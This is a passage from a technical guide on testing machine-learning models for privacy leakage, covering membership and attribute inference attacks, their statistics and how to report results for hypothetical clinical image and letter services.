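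If the changes at four such positions are +0.6, +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2, the ratio is 1.0/0.2 = 5. For a non-member with changes of +0.3, +0.2, −0.3 and −0.1, the ratio is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25.

Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 passages from news articles for up to three epochs, keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They either updated all the parameters or used LoRA, a method that trains only adapters.

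| Model | Method | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Full fine-tuning | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | LoRA | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion parameters | Full fine-tuning | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion parameters | LoRA | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Full fine-tuning | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | LoRA | 17.6% | 4.3% |

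The larger models were still almost completely exposed when the checkpoint was chosen by validation loss. In a separate test on GPT-2-XL with 1,000 members, the TPR at an FPR of 1% was 54% after one epoch and 90% after three.

LoRA leaked much less than full fine-tuning at every model size, and the gap was far larger than the one between adapters and full fine-tuning in image classifiers. However, LoRA's advantage shrank as the models grew, and Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA configuration. A LoRA model that has learned little from the private texts will also leak little about them, so a developer has to compare the quality of the drafted letters before concluding that LoRA reduces leakage without making the letters worse.

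The kind of text mattered too. Against an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA, the attack had an AUC of 0.952 on medical abstracts and 0.886 on company emails. At an FPR of 1%, it identified 46% of the training abstracts and 3% of the training emails. Nobody can tell from these figures whether clinic letters would be closer to the abstracts or the emails, so the developer has to test its own letters.

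### Testing the letter service

As with the images, the non-members should be a random held-out share of the same private set. The developer fine-tunes with the real settings and tests the result:

1. Before fine-tuning, assign 8,000 of the 40,000 patients at random to the held-out group, and keep letters that copy one another on the same side.
2. Score both groups with the untouched base model. It should not be able to tell them apart, so the AUC should be very close to 0.5. In one of Banaei and colleagues' comparisons the two sides came from different file formats, and a model that had trained on neither separated them with an AUC of 0.84.
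3. Fine-tune for the number of epochs planned for release, with the same method and learning-rate schedule, and attack the exact checkpoint that clinics will use.
4. Attack it by comparing it with the base model. Also train small prediction models on half of the held-out letters and count false alarms on the other half, then swap the halves so that all 8,000 serve as test non-members.
5. Report the TPR at FPRs of 1% and 0.1%, which correspond to 80 and 8 false alarms, with separate thresholds for short and long letters and for each type of letter. A single threshold can hide a type that is easy to identify.
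6. Test extraction by giving the model the opening of each training letter and of each held-out letter, and compare how probable it finds the rest.

If the result is too high, the developer can try fewer epochs or LoRA and run the test again. Neither attack in step 4 requires training another large model, but the assessor needs the probability of every token, which the public service may not return. An outsider who sees only the drafted letters would probably do worse than the assessor.

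Some clinics may want to keep their participation confidential. Holding out individual letters does not test this well, because fine-tuning on some of a clinic's letters probably raises the probability the model assigns to its other letters too, as with the unseen scientific papers. The developer would have to hold out whole clinics and check whether the model assigns higher probability to letters from the clinics that took part. With only a few clinics, the result would be imprecise.

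### What remains untested in the base model

Comparing the release model with the base model measures only what fine-tuning changed. If the base model's maker had already trained on some of the hospital's letters, both models would have learned them, and the attack would understate the exposure of those patients. Step 2 might not reveal this either, because the maker could have used letters from both groups.

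The assessor cannot fill the gap with a low-compute attack on the base model. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, attacks without a second model scored barely above chance on documents that had measurably changed the model. Later training by the supplier does not remove the documents' traces. After the official steps that turn OLMo 2 1B into a chat assistant, 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697.

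As with any pre-trained model, the assessment should list the pre-training data as untested. The test covers the 32,000 patients whose letters the developer used, but not anyone whose information reached the base model through the web, a data supplier or an earlier hospital contract. People whose text appears many times in the pre-training data are the most likely to be exposed.

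## Choosing an attack and reading its result

Some attacks can require at least a hundred times as much training as others, and one that requires little may find nothing in a model that leaks a great deal. For the image service, the attack that requires the least is a single loss threshold, which needs no extra models. The one that requires the most is LiRA with 256 shadow models, which compares each scan's score with its scores on models trained with and without that scan. Two other attacks fall between these two.

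### RMIA and quantile regression

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed RMIA (short for robust membership inference attack) for assessors who can train only a few shadow models. LiRA needs many because it estimates the spread of each record's scores. RMIA estimates only an average for each record and gets the rest of its information by comparing the record with others:

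1. Divide the target model's confidence in the record's correct class by the average confidence of the shadow models, half of which should have trained on the record.
2. Do the same for many other records from the same population that the target did not train on.
3. Find the share of these comparison records whose ratio is smaller than that of the record under test by a factor of at least γ, which is 1 or more.
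4. Flag the record as a member if this share reaches a threshold β.

Suppose the release model gives a scan a confidence of 0.95 and the shadow models average 0.70, a ratio of 1.36. For a comparison scan, the corresponding confidences are 0.90 and 0.92, a ratio of 0.98. The first ratio is 1.39 times the second, so this comparison counts towards membership if γ is 1 but not if γ is 2. With γ at 1, classifying a scan as a member only if its ratio is higher than those of 99.9% of the comparison scans gives an expected FPR of 0.1%.

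With a single shadow model on CIFAR-100, RMIA's AUC was at least 25% higher than LiRA's, and its TPR at zero false positives was about ten times as high. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also report that RMIA beats LiRA with any number of shadow models.

The quantile regression attack in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2023) needs only one extra model, whose architecture need not resemble the service's. The attacker queries the target model on known non-members, records its scores, and trains the extra model to predict, from the image alone, a score that only a chosen share of similar non-members would exceed. The attack flags as a member any image whose actual score is higher than this prediction. For a share of 0.1%, the training loss adds 0.999 for each unit by which a prediction is too low and 0.001 for each unit by which it is too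 high, which pushes the prediction up until about one non-member in 1,000 exceeds it.

Against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this attack outperformed LiRA at every FPR, although Bertran and colleagues could train only eight shadow models for the comparison and took LiRA's 64-model results from the original publication. On CIFAR-10 it beat a single loss threshold but not the shadow-model attacks. They attribute this to the smaller amount of data. The image service would have the same difficulty, because if the second model learned from 4,000 of the held-out images, leaving the other 4,000 for counting false alarms, only about four images would lie above the threshold it has to learn.

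### How the attacks compare

Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, attacked a small Wide ResNet that they trained from scratch on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* covers models in which only the last layer was new. The last column of the table gives its results for CIFAR-100 with 128 images per class.

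| Attack | Models to train | TPR at 0.1% FPR, from scratch | TPR at 1% FPR, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0 | 0.0% | 1% |
| Quantile regression | 1 | not tested | 2% |
| RMIA | 2 | 2.6% | not tested |
| RMIA | 64 | 5.2% | 22% |
| RMIA | 256 | 5.0% | not tested |
| LiRA | 16 | 4.6% | not tested |
| LiRA | 64 | 6.6% | 31% |
| LiRA | 256 | 9.7% | not tested |

RMIA reaches about half of its full power with two models and stops improving beyond 64, whereas LiRA keeps improving. With 256 models, LiRA identified almost twice as many members as RMIA, which contradicts the claim that RMIA is always stronger. The ranking depends on the data too. With 16 images per class on CIFAR-100, RMIA was slightly ahead at an FPR of 1% (77% against 71%), and with 2,048 per class on CIFAR-10 the two performed equally well. On the fine-tuned models, RMIA was also sensitive to γ, and only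 γ = 2 worked consistently across training-set sizes.

An assessor who has trained shadow models for LiRA can run RMIA on the same models with little computation beyond querying them. This is worth doing because LiRA missed about 7% of the records that Pollock and colleagues found exposed to at least one of three shadow-model attacks.

The compute is considerable but feasible for a small network. Jebreel and Sánchez needed about 7 minutes to train one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 29 hours to train 256, and the queries added 15% to 17%. When only the last layer is new, 64 shadow models seem to be enough, since LiRA's results hardly changed with more. The image service fine-tunes every layer, so it would be safer to run LiRA with 64 models and again with 128. If the TPR rises noticeably, the attack has not reached its full strength.

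### Ranking patients by their saved training losses

Pollock and colleagues use information from training that an outsider never sees. They save each training record's loss after every epoch and calculate the interquartile range of these losses (the 75th percentile minus the 25th). A routine scan whose loss drops to 0.2 within three epochs and stays low might have a range of about 0.1. An unusual scan whose loss falls slowly from 3 to 0.2 over the whole run might have a range of about 2. The second pattern suggests that the model could not predict the scan from what it had learned about other patients and eventually memorised it.

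LiRA with 256 shadow models flagged 2,435 of the 25,000 members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flagged 92% of the 250 records with the widest loss ranges during training, compared with 21% of the 250 with the highest final loss and about 10% expected for a random selection. It also flagged 76% of the 1,250 records with the widest loss ranges, which made up 39% of all the records it flagged. Saving the losses added about 1% to the training time, or about 20% when it required a separate pass over unaltered images.

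The method ranks records but has no threshold. Even a model that leaks nothing has a most variable 1% of records, so the developer can use the ranking to decide which patients to examine first, but not to tell whether any of them is at risk. Pollock and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, until training accuracy exceeded 99%. The image service would have only ten loss values per patient from a strongly regularised run, so the ranking might be much less accurate for this service. The developer could check the ranking once against LiRA and then use it between full assessments.

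### Why a failed attack proves little

The TPR of any attack is a lower limit on what a better attack could achieve. Pollock and colleagues also tested an attack by Ye and colleagues that scores a record by the share of shadow models that are less confident about it than the target is. With 128 shadow models, its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 4.2%. With 32, its TPR was 0.0%, although the target and the AUC of 0.66 were the same. This is probably because 32 models allow only 33 different scores, so too many non-members tie for the highest one. An assessor who ran only the 32-model version would have reported that nobody was exposed, although LiRA could identify almost a tenth of the members.

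A defence can also defeat a particular attack without removing the leak. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, retested five defences with attacks adapted to each one and aimed at the most exposed records. They found about ten times as much leakage as the usual evaluation. One of the defences replaces the model's confidences with random values that keep the classes in the same order. Attacks that read confidences then fail, but an attack that uses only the predicted class can still work. If the image service's developer rounds or hides the probabilities, the assessor should therefore test with an attack that does not depend on them.

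An attack with more access can reveal leakage that LiRA misses. The inverse Hessian attack in *Empirical Comparison* uses the model's parameters, the curvature of its loss and every training record except the one under test. On lymph-node tissue with 16,384 images per class, it identified 5% of members at an FPR of 1%, while LiRA identified 1%, the same as guessing. The inverse Hessian result varied considerably between repetitions. Still, a LiRA test that finds no leakage is weak evidence of safety against an insider who has the parameters and most of the data.

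Before reporting a low figure, the assessor should therefore show that the attack works on a model known to leak. For the image service, a deliberately overfitted control model could be small:

1. Take 6,400 of the images and train the control on a random half for 100 epochs, from the same ImageNet parameters but without dropout, augmentation or weight decay. This costs as much as one run of the release model.
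2. Train 64 shadow models in the same way, each on a random half of the 6,400.
3. Attack the control with the same code as the release model and record the TPR at an FPR of 1%, which allows 32 false alarms.

The control's TPR should be far above 1%, as it was for the model that Rahmani and colleagues trained without augmentation. If it is close to 1%, something in the test is broken, such as a membership list in the wrong order or different image preprocessing. This control shows only that the attack can detect heavy memorisation.

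Canaries make a more demanding test because the model that trains on them uses the service's real settings. Aerni and colleagues chose 500 CIFAR-10 images and trained 64 models, each on a random half of the 500 plus all the other 49,500 images. They attacked each model using the remaining 63 as shadow models. This produced 32,000 guesses, about half of them on non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to about 16 false positives. When the canaries were deliberately mislabelled images, LiRA's TPR on them came close to its TPR on the single most exposed image in the dataset.

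The developer of the image service could do the same with 64 copies of the model that it never releases. If the attack misses the mislabelled scans, the assessor should check how the copies classify them. If copies give a scan its true class even when they trained on the wrong label, they have not memorised that label, which is a good sign for the training recipe. If they give the wrong label only when they trained on it, the attack has missed obvious memorisation. Mislabelled canaries do not suit models that learn from images without using their labels, because these models cannot memorise a wrong label.

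### From flagged records to reliable conclusions

An attacker who flags a patient wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, PPV, and it depends on the base rate π, the share of members among the people the attacker would plausibly test:

PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The image service has 32,000 patients, so the base rate is 1% if the attacker draws from 3.2 million people who have had a similar scan, and 10% if the attacker can narrow the group to 320,000. Most publications use balanced tests, where the base rate is 50%.

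The threshold matters as much as the base rate. Jebreel and Sánchez set it from shadow models, as an outsider would have to. They attacked each of 256 models in turn, using the median of the thresholds that suited the other 255. They aimed for an FPR of 0.001% and repeated the test at 0.1%. The table gives their results for the full version of LiRA on CIFAR-10 at a base rate of 1%. The fifth column gives the PPV calculated with the formula from the average TPR and FPR. The last column gives their own figure, the mean PPV of the individual models with its standard deviation.

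| Training recipe | Intended FPR | Average TPR | Average FPR | PPV from the averages | Average of the models' PPVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.001% | 3.990% | 0.002% | 95% | 94.7% ± 6.1 |
| Regularised | 0.001% | 0.224% | 0.033% | 6% | 66.5% ± 34.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.001% | 0.084% | 0.017% | 5% | 49.1% ± 44.9 |
| Standard | 0.1% | 10.245% | 0.101% | 51% | 51.2% ± 5.3 |
| Regularised | 0.1% | 2.826% | 0.189% | 13% | 21.6% ± 7.2 |
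| Fine-tuned | 0.1% | 0.559% | 0.112% | 5% | 5.2% ± 1.3 |

For the fine-tuned models at the stricter setting, the formula gives

(0.01 × 0.084) / (0.01 × 0.084 + 0.99 × 0.017) = 0.00084 / 0.01767 = 4.8%.

If 10,000 of a million people were members, an attacker would correctly flag about 8 people and wrongly flag about 168, so about 5% of those flagged would be members. The average of the models' own positive predictive values is ten times as high.

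The difference comes from the small number of false alarms. Each model had about 25,000 non-members, so one false alarm gives an FPR of 0.004%. If the attack raises no false alarms on a model, its PPV is 100%, however few members it catches. At a TPR of 0.084%, a single false alarm lowers the PPV to 17.5%. If 45% of the models had no false alarms and the others had PPVs averaging 8%, the mean would be 49% and the standard deviation about 46 points, close to the reported values. The reported mean could therefore arise even if few or no models had a PPV near 49%.

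The two figures also weight the models differently. Averaging the PPVs gives every model equal weight, even one with only a few flags that all happen to be right, while applying the formula to the average rates gives every flag equal weight, so a few models with dozens of false alarms lower the result. The developer can't learn from either figure which kind of model it is about to release. At an intended FPR of 0.1%, the two figures are nearly equal for the fine-tuned models, because a typical model then has about 28 false alarms and chance matters much less.

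The assessor should therefore report the distribution of PPV across the models, giving the number with no false alarms, the median PPV and the worst tenth. An observed PPV of 100% for the release model alone would mean little, because zero false alarms among 8,000 non-members is compatible with a true FPR of up to 0.037%. At that FPR, with a TPR of 0.084% and a base rate of 1%, the PPV would be about 2%.

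These results also affect the choice of attack. The version of LiRA with one pooled estimate of spread had the same average TPR against the fine-tuned models, 0.084%, but an average FPR of only 0.002%, so its PPV, computed from the averages, is about 30% instead of 5%. When thresholds came from the target model itself, every version had a PPV of exactly 100%. An FPR of 0.001% on 25,000 non-members allows only 0.25 false positives, so the threshold was above every non-member's score.

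### How far two runs agree

An auditor might use a list of flagged patients to decide who needs protection. To test whether the flagged records stay the same, Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with identical settings but different random seeds. For each run, they listed every record that LiRA correctly identified as a training member in at least one of the models trained on it.

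At an intended FPR of 0.001%, two runs shared on average 954 of the 2,142 records that appeared on either list, an agreement of about 50%. Only 367 of the 4,833 records that appeared on at least one of the 12 lists were on all 12, which is 7.6%. At an intended FPR of 0.1%, agreement was 52% for two runs and 15% for all 12. Changes to the batch size, augmentation or architecture reduced agreement further.

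The 7.6% makes the runs look less consistent than they are, because a record must be flagged in every run to count as shared but in only one to count toward the total. Any percentage calculated this way falls as runs are added. The overlap between two runs is easier to interpret. Roughly 60% of the records flagged in one were also flagged in the other, which is far more than chance would produce but not enough for a developer who intends to remove or protect exactly the flagged patients.

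Rankings were steadier, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between two runs when Jebreel and Sánchez ordered the 50,000 records by the gap between LiRA's scores for models that had trained on them and models that had not. Two runs shared on average only 330 of their top 500 records (1%), but about 70% of the records that fell out of the top 1% stayed within the top 3%, and 90% within the top 6%. A developer looking for exposed patients should therefore examine a broader group, such as the 5% with the highest scores, instead of only those above a strict threshold.

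In these experiments the models changed along with the attack, so, as Jebreel and Sánchez point out, the instability does not mean that a particular released model puts nobody at risk. The assessor can measure the two sources of variation separately. Attacking the same release model with two separate sets of 128 shadow models shows how much the attack's result depends on chance. Retraining the model with a new seed and attacking again shows how much the set of exposed patients might change in the next version of the service.

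### The case for testing the worst-off records

Aerni and colleagues object to averaging attack results over a dataset, even at a low FPR. They describe a model that outputs 1 if one particular person is in its training data and 0 otherwise. The model fully reveals that person's membership, but in a test over the whole dataset the attack's TPR exceeds its FPR by at most one divided by the number of records. Adding more people to the dataset therefore makes the model look safer without reducing that person's exposure.

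They then measured how much the risk varies between images. Using 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, they calculated the TPR for each image separately, with a threshold that wrongly flagged that image in at most 0.1% of the models that had not trained on it. The TPR was 99.9% for the most exposed image, compared with about 4% for the whole dataset. It was 63% across the 500 most exposed images, so the risk falls off quickly after the first few. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a bird on a car or a boat on land.

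A low base rate does little to protect such a record. With a TPR of 99.9%, an FPR of 0.1% and a base rate of 1%, a positive result is correct 91% of the time. With the dataset's average TPR of 4%, it is correct 29% of the time. However, this calculation assumes that the attacker used thousands of models to fit a threshold to one image, which few outsiders could afford. The models were also trained from scratch, so 99.9% is not an estimate of the TPR for a fine-tuned clinical service.

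Regularisation does not entirely prevent membership inference. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, a network trained with dropout and a penalty on large parameters had the best test accuracy of the versions tested, 91.8%, but a simple loss attack on it still had an AUC of 0.56. Most of the records the attack caught at an FPR of 1% were at the edges of their classes, such as an image of a cat behind a red net. However, the network classified 99.85% of its training images correctly, so it was arguably still overfitted.

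### The reply that such tests overstate risk

In a critical review, Jebreel and colleagues set conditions for counting an attack as a real threat. The data must be capable of disclosing something unequivocal. The target model's accuracy gap must be at most 10 points, and its test accuracy must be within 5% of the best available. The attack must identify some members at an FPR near zero, with a PPV of at least 95% at a base rate of 10%, and must take less computation than training the target model. They conclude that the attacks they reviewed do not meet these conditions on realistic data and models, and that relying on these attacks as tests leads developers to sacrifice accuracy for protection they do not need.

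The PPV condition requires a TPR at least 171 times the FPR, which is demanding but easy to check. LiRA's ratio of TPR to FPR was about 5 against the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models at either threshold, so a flag on an average record would be far from conclusive. Against the standard models, the ratio was about 2,000 at the stricter threshold. Although overconfident, the standard models also meet the condition on the accuracy gap, so a limit on that gap does not exclude the models that Jebreel and Sánchez regard as unrealistic.

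The cost condition is harder to accept. It automatically excludes LiRA because LiRA trains many models, but the attacker trains them only once and can then test any number of patients. Twenty-nine hours of computing is not much for an insurer or a journalist. The EU's data protection regulation may still support the critics, because it considers which means are reasonably likely to be used, taking cost and time into account.

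An attack with a PPV below 95% can also do harm. Raising the estimated chance that someone is in an addiction dataset from 1% to 5% proves nothing about them, but a 50% chance might be enough for an employer to act on. The critics' objection to overconfident models is a reason to test the service's own model, but an average conceals the risk to unusual patients whichever model the assessor tests. The assessor should therefore use the strongest attack available, examine the records most at risk, and state separately what a realistic outsider could conclude.

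### What to report

For the image service, the result should include:

1. The attacks and versions used, the number of shadow models, how the assessor set the thresholds, and the TPR on the overfitted control and on the canaries.
2. The TPR and FPR with the numbers behind them and 95% intervals. Suppose LiRA flags 224 of 32,000 members and 8 of 8,000 non-members. The TPR is 0.7%, with an interval of about 0.6% to 0.8%, but the FPR could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.20%.
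3. The PPV at base rates of 1%, 10% and 50%, with the range that the FPR interval allows. In the same example, the PPV at a base rate of 10% is 44%, but it could be between about 28% and 64%. The distribution of PPVs across the shadow models, each attacked in turn, belongs next to it.
4. Results from several seeds. Five retrained copies of the release model can share one set of shadow models, so they add only five training runs. The report should give the lowest and highest TPR as well as the average.
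5. Separate figures for each class, clinic and patient group, with the number of non-members in each and the lowest FPR that number supports.
6. Per-record results for the most exposed patients, as a ranking of the top 5% with a note on how far it changed between runs. Only about 51 of the 256 shadow models leave out any given scan, so they cannot support a claim about one patient at an FPR below about 2%.

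## Testing for attribute inference

Researchers use the term "attribute inference" for two different ways of learning an undisclosed fact about a person, and a change in training that weakens one may have no effect on the other.

### A missing field or an unrelated trait

The missing-field attack suits models that take tables of data. Suppose the developer trains another service on the records of 40,000 patients, again using 32,000 for training. It predicts which of ten treatments a patient will need, and one input field records whether the patient smokes. An attacker who knows all the other fields, and the treatment the patient received, could proceed as follows:

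1. Query the model with smoking set to "yes" and note its confidence in the treatment the patient received.
2. Do the same with smoking set to "no".
3. Multiply each confidence by the share of similar people who have that value, and choose the value with the higher result.

If the model's confidences are 0.62 for "yes" and 0.55 for "no", they favour "yes". But if only 30% of similar patients smoke, multiplying each confidence by the share of patients with that answer gives 0.19 for "yes" and 0.39 for "no", so the attacker answers "no". The attack needs only black-box access.

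The representation attack reads a trait unrelated to the model's task from the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. Liu and colleagues ran it in *ML-Doctor*:

1. Collect images of people whose trait, such as sex, the attacker knows.
2. Run them through the network and record the output of its second-to-last layer, called the representation.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the trait from the representation.
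4. Run the target person's image through the network and apply the classifier.

This attack requires the person's image and access to the network's internal values. Clinics using the image service see only ten probabilities, so they could not run the attack in this form unless the developer installed the model on their computers. The missing-field attack does not apply to the image service, because an image has no field to leave blank.

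### What an attacker could guess without the model

Someone who knows a patient's age, occupation and treatment can often guess whether they smoke without querying any model. Statisticians fill gaps in survey data the same way, which they call imputation. An attribute inference attack may therefore be right 70% of the time without any information from the model.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested how much access to a model improves guesses of a missing field over imputation. They trained neural networks to predict high income from 50,000 US census records and surgical procedures from 50,000 Texas hospital records. For imputation, they trained a separate network to predict the missing field from the record's other fields. The table gives the share of correct guesses.

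| Method | Sex, census | Race, census | Sex, hospitals | Ethnicity, hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Model's confidence alone | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| Confidence multiplied by the imputed probability | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

Jayaraman and Evans conclude that an attacker with black-box access rarely learns anything they could not work out without the model. In three of the four columns, access to the model improved on imputation by only one or two points. For sex in the census data the improvement was five points, more than the variation between trials, so the conclusion does not hold in every case.

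They also consider average accuracy a poor measure, because the people with the rarer value usually have the most to lose. They therefore had each attack select, from 10,000 training patients, the 100 it ranked most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of the patients were Hispanic. They added a white-box attack, which uses the attacker's own records to find the ten units in the network whose activity best tracks ethnicity, then ranks the patients by those units' activity. The table gives the share of each attack's 100 selections who were Hispanic.

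| Attacker's own records | Imputation | Black-box attack with imputation | White-box attack alone | White-box attack with imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 58% | 49% | 59% |
| 500 | 39% | 47% | 52% | 62% |
| 50 | 24% | 35% | 47% | 42% |

An attacker with 5,000 records did not need the model to infer the attribute. When the attacker had only 50, imputation did worse than picking patients at random, and the model's parameters made up for much of the missing knowledge. An insider could run this white-box attack, but an outsider who can only query the service could not.

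Some of the attacks' gains over imputation may come from weak baselines. In the census data, where the task was to find Asian people, about 25% of imputation's top 100 predictions were correct with 500 records, compared with 55% with only 50. A method that gets worse with ten times as much data is probably badly tuned, and comparing an attack with it makes the model look leakier than it is. An assessor should put as much effort into the imputation model as into the attack.

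Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, think that imputation is a weaker competitor in practice because outsiders seldom have data that match the training set. On an older census dataset, two black-box attacks were right about 70% and 71% of the time. In the training data, 52% of people had the sensitive value. When only 10% or 20% of the attacker's records had it, imputation did worse than both attacks, whether the attacker had 100 records or 5,000. This mismatch is large, though, and an attacker could often correct it by looking up the true share in public statistics. The assessor should therefore run imputation with several amounts of data and with both matched and mismatched records.

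### Comparing members with everyone else

Imputation shows what an attacker could infer without a model, but not whether contributing a record harmed the patient. To find that out, the assessor has to compare the attack with one by someone who has the same side information but no access to a model trained on that patient's record. Yeom and colleagues do this by defining attribute advantage as the attack's success on members of the training set minus its success on people outside it.

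They calculated this advantage for a model that predicts a number, such as a drug dose. The attacker tries both values of a yes-or-no attribute and keeps the one that brings the prediction closer to the true dose. Suppose the two values are equally common and the model's errors follow a bell curve, with standard deviation σ_S on training records and σ_D on new ones. If changing the attribute shifts the prediction by τ, the attacker is right about a member with probability Φ(τ/2σ_S) and about anyone else with probability Φ(τ/2σ_D), where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve below z. The table uses σ_S = 1 and σ_D = 2.

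| Shift in the prediction, τ | Correct about members | Correct about others | Attribute advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 60% | 9 points |
| 3 | 93% | 77% | 16 points |
| 10 | 100% | 99% | 0.6 points |

Without overfitting, σ_S equals σ_D and the advantage is zero. The advantage is also close to zero in the last row, where the attacker infers the attribute correctly for almost everyone. A low attribute advantage therefore means that joining the training set adds little risk, but an attacker can still be able to infer the attribute.

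In experiments on a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, the attribute advantage for two genetic markers rose as the model overfitted, but stayed below the membership advantage. On Netflix film ratings, none of the attacks could reliably tell whether a user had rated a particular film.

An attribute advantage always brings an equal membership advantage, because the attacker can predict the attribute of someone whose true value they know and call that person a member if the prediction is right. A membership attack is much less useful for inferring attributes. Suppose it flags 60% of members and 20% of non-members. For a yes-or-no attribute, the attacker tosses a coin to pick a value, adds it to the record, and answers only if the membership attack flags the completed record. They name the correct value for 30% of members and 10% of non-members, an advantage of 20 percentage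 points. Answering with the coin toss every time would be right for 50% of both groups, yet would give no advantage. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can score higher under their definition by doing worse on non-members.

The two comparisons gave very different results when the hospital model was trained with differential privacy (DP). Jayaraman and Evans used DP at ε = 1, which lowered the model's test accuracy from 46% to 30%. The white-box attack was then correct for 49% of its top 100 guesses among training patients and 48% among others, a gain of 1 point in the members-against-others comparison. But an attacker with only 50 records was correct for 46% of their top 100, compared with 24% for imputation, a gain of 22 points. DP limited what an attacker could learn from the model about individual patients, but the attacker could still learn how ethnicity relates to the other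 fields.

Removing people from the training set did not protect them much either. In the ordinary hospital model, Jayaraman and Evans found on average 39 patients whom the white-box attack correctly identified as Hispanic and imputation did not. After they removed these patients and retrained the model, the attack still identified about 23 of them.

### Why members are easier to find than missing fields

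An attacker who uses membership inference to fill in a record's missing fields must distinguish the real record from copies that differ only in those fields. Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, found that membership attacks are poor at this because a classifier gives nearly the same output for a record and its near neighbours. On records of places people had visited, each with 467 yes-or-no fields, a loss attack could barely distinguish members from copies with one to three fields changed. With ten changed, its AUC was about 0.7.

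The test hid 15 fields of each record in the location and shopping data, and 5 of the 50 numbers summarising each photograph. The attacker tried every combination of values and kept the one that made the record look most like a member. An exact result required every hidden field to be right. An approximate result, for the yes-or-no data, required at least 8 of the 15 to be right, which random guessing achieves half the time. The table gives the attacker's success rate on members minus its success rate on non-members.

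| Data | Membership AUC | Exact recovery | Approximate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations, 30 classes | 0.909 | 0.08 points | 5.5 points |
| Shopping, 100 classes | 0.842 | 0.42 points | 9.6 points |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 0.967 | 0.08 points | 4.5 points |

Recovering 15 fields at once is hard, but Zhao and colleagues report only slightly better results with a single field missing. They attribute the difference from the warfarin results to the type of model. A predicted dose varies continuously, so a patient's true dose gives the attacker more information than a class label would.

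Their title overstates these results. They describe their measure as the gain from having the model, but the formula compares members with non-members, as Yeom and colleagues' does. An attack that recovered a field for 90% of members and 90% of non-members would therefore score zero. Their experiments show that classifiers rarely reveal a field because the person was in the training set, but they do not rule out that classifiers learn general patterns that help an attacker infer it for anyone.

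### Groups that are easier to guess

Kabir and colleagues found that such patterns can expose some groups much more than others. They built training sets from census data in which the correlation between marital status and income differed between men and women, then attacked models trained on them. As they raised the correlation for one sex and lowered it for the other, the attacks became more accurate on the first group and less accurate on the second.

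In one example, the correlation between marital status and income class was 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women, in absolute value. Both attributes were evenly balanced, so the more common marital status in each income class applied to 80% of the men and 70% of the women. An attacker who knew these percentages could guess marital status with the same accuracy without the model, so the model matters when outsiders do not know them.

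An attacker can also find the exposed groups using only black-box queries. They query the model on each record with every possible value of the sensitive field and compare its confidences. Groups with larger typical differences have stronger correlations and are more exposed. Kabir and colleagues used this method to choose which groups to attack and report much higher accuracy than when they attacked everyone.

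The correlation, not the size of the group, explains these results. Small groups may still be at a disadvantage because an outsider's data contain few of their members, so imputation works poorly for them and the model can reveal more. The assessor should report the gain over imputation separately for each group.

### Traits the network computes for everyone

In the *ML-Doctor* experiments, the representation attack was right about 80% of the time on UTKFace, where the model classified faces by race and the attacker tried to infer the person's sex. On CelebA, the attacker tried to infer which of four combinations of sex and age group a person belonged to. The attack was right 71.9% of the time when it was trained on part of the model's training data and 72.6% when it was trained on other images from the same source.

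Liu and colleagues scored this attack on images that the model had not trained on, so its success cannot depend on memorising those people. The trait is visible in the photograph, and the network computes similar features for anyone's face. Some features that help with the model's own task can also reveal the trait. On CelebA, for example, the task included recognising heavy make-up, which is probably a strong clue to sex. This explains why real training data gave the attacker no benefit and why the attack's accuracy had no clear link to overfitting.

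The accuracies also do not show how much the model helped, because an attacker with the photograph could train an ordinary classifier to recognise the person's sex. The attack is more worrying if a hospital shares representations instead of images, believing that the representations are anonymous. The recipient then has no photograph, and the representation may be the only way to learn the trait.

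For the image service, the assessor could test an insider's gain in three steps:

1. Train a small classifier to predict sex from the release model's representations of 1,000 held-out scans.
2. Train the same kind of classifier on representations from the original ImageNet network, which has seen none of the patients.
3. Score both on the other 7,000 held-out scans and on 7,000 training scans.

If the release model does better than the ImageNet network on both groups, fine-tuning has made sex easier to read from anyone's scan. If its lead is larger on the training scans, it has also memorised something about the patients in them.

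### How the four settings affect attribute risk

**Training-set size** matters for the part of the missing-field risk that comes from a person's own record. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of shopping records:

| Records | Accuracy gap | Exact recovery | Approximate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 36.8 points | 0.24 points | 11.8 points |
| 100,000 | 23.7 points | 0.40 points | 6.6 points |
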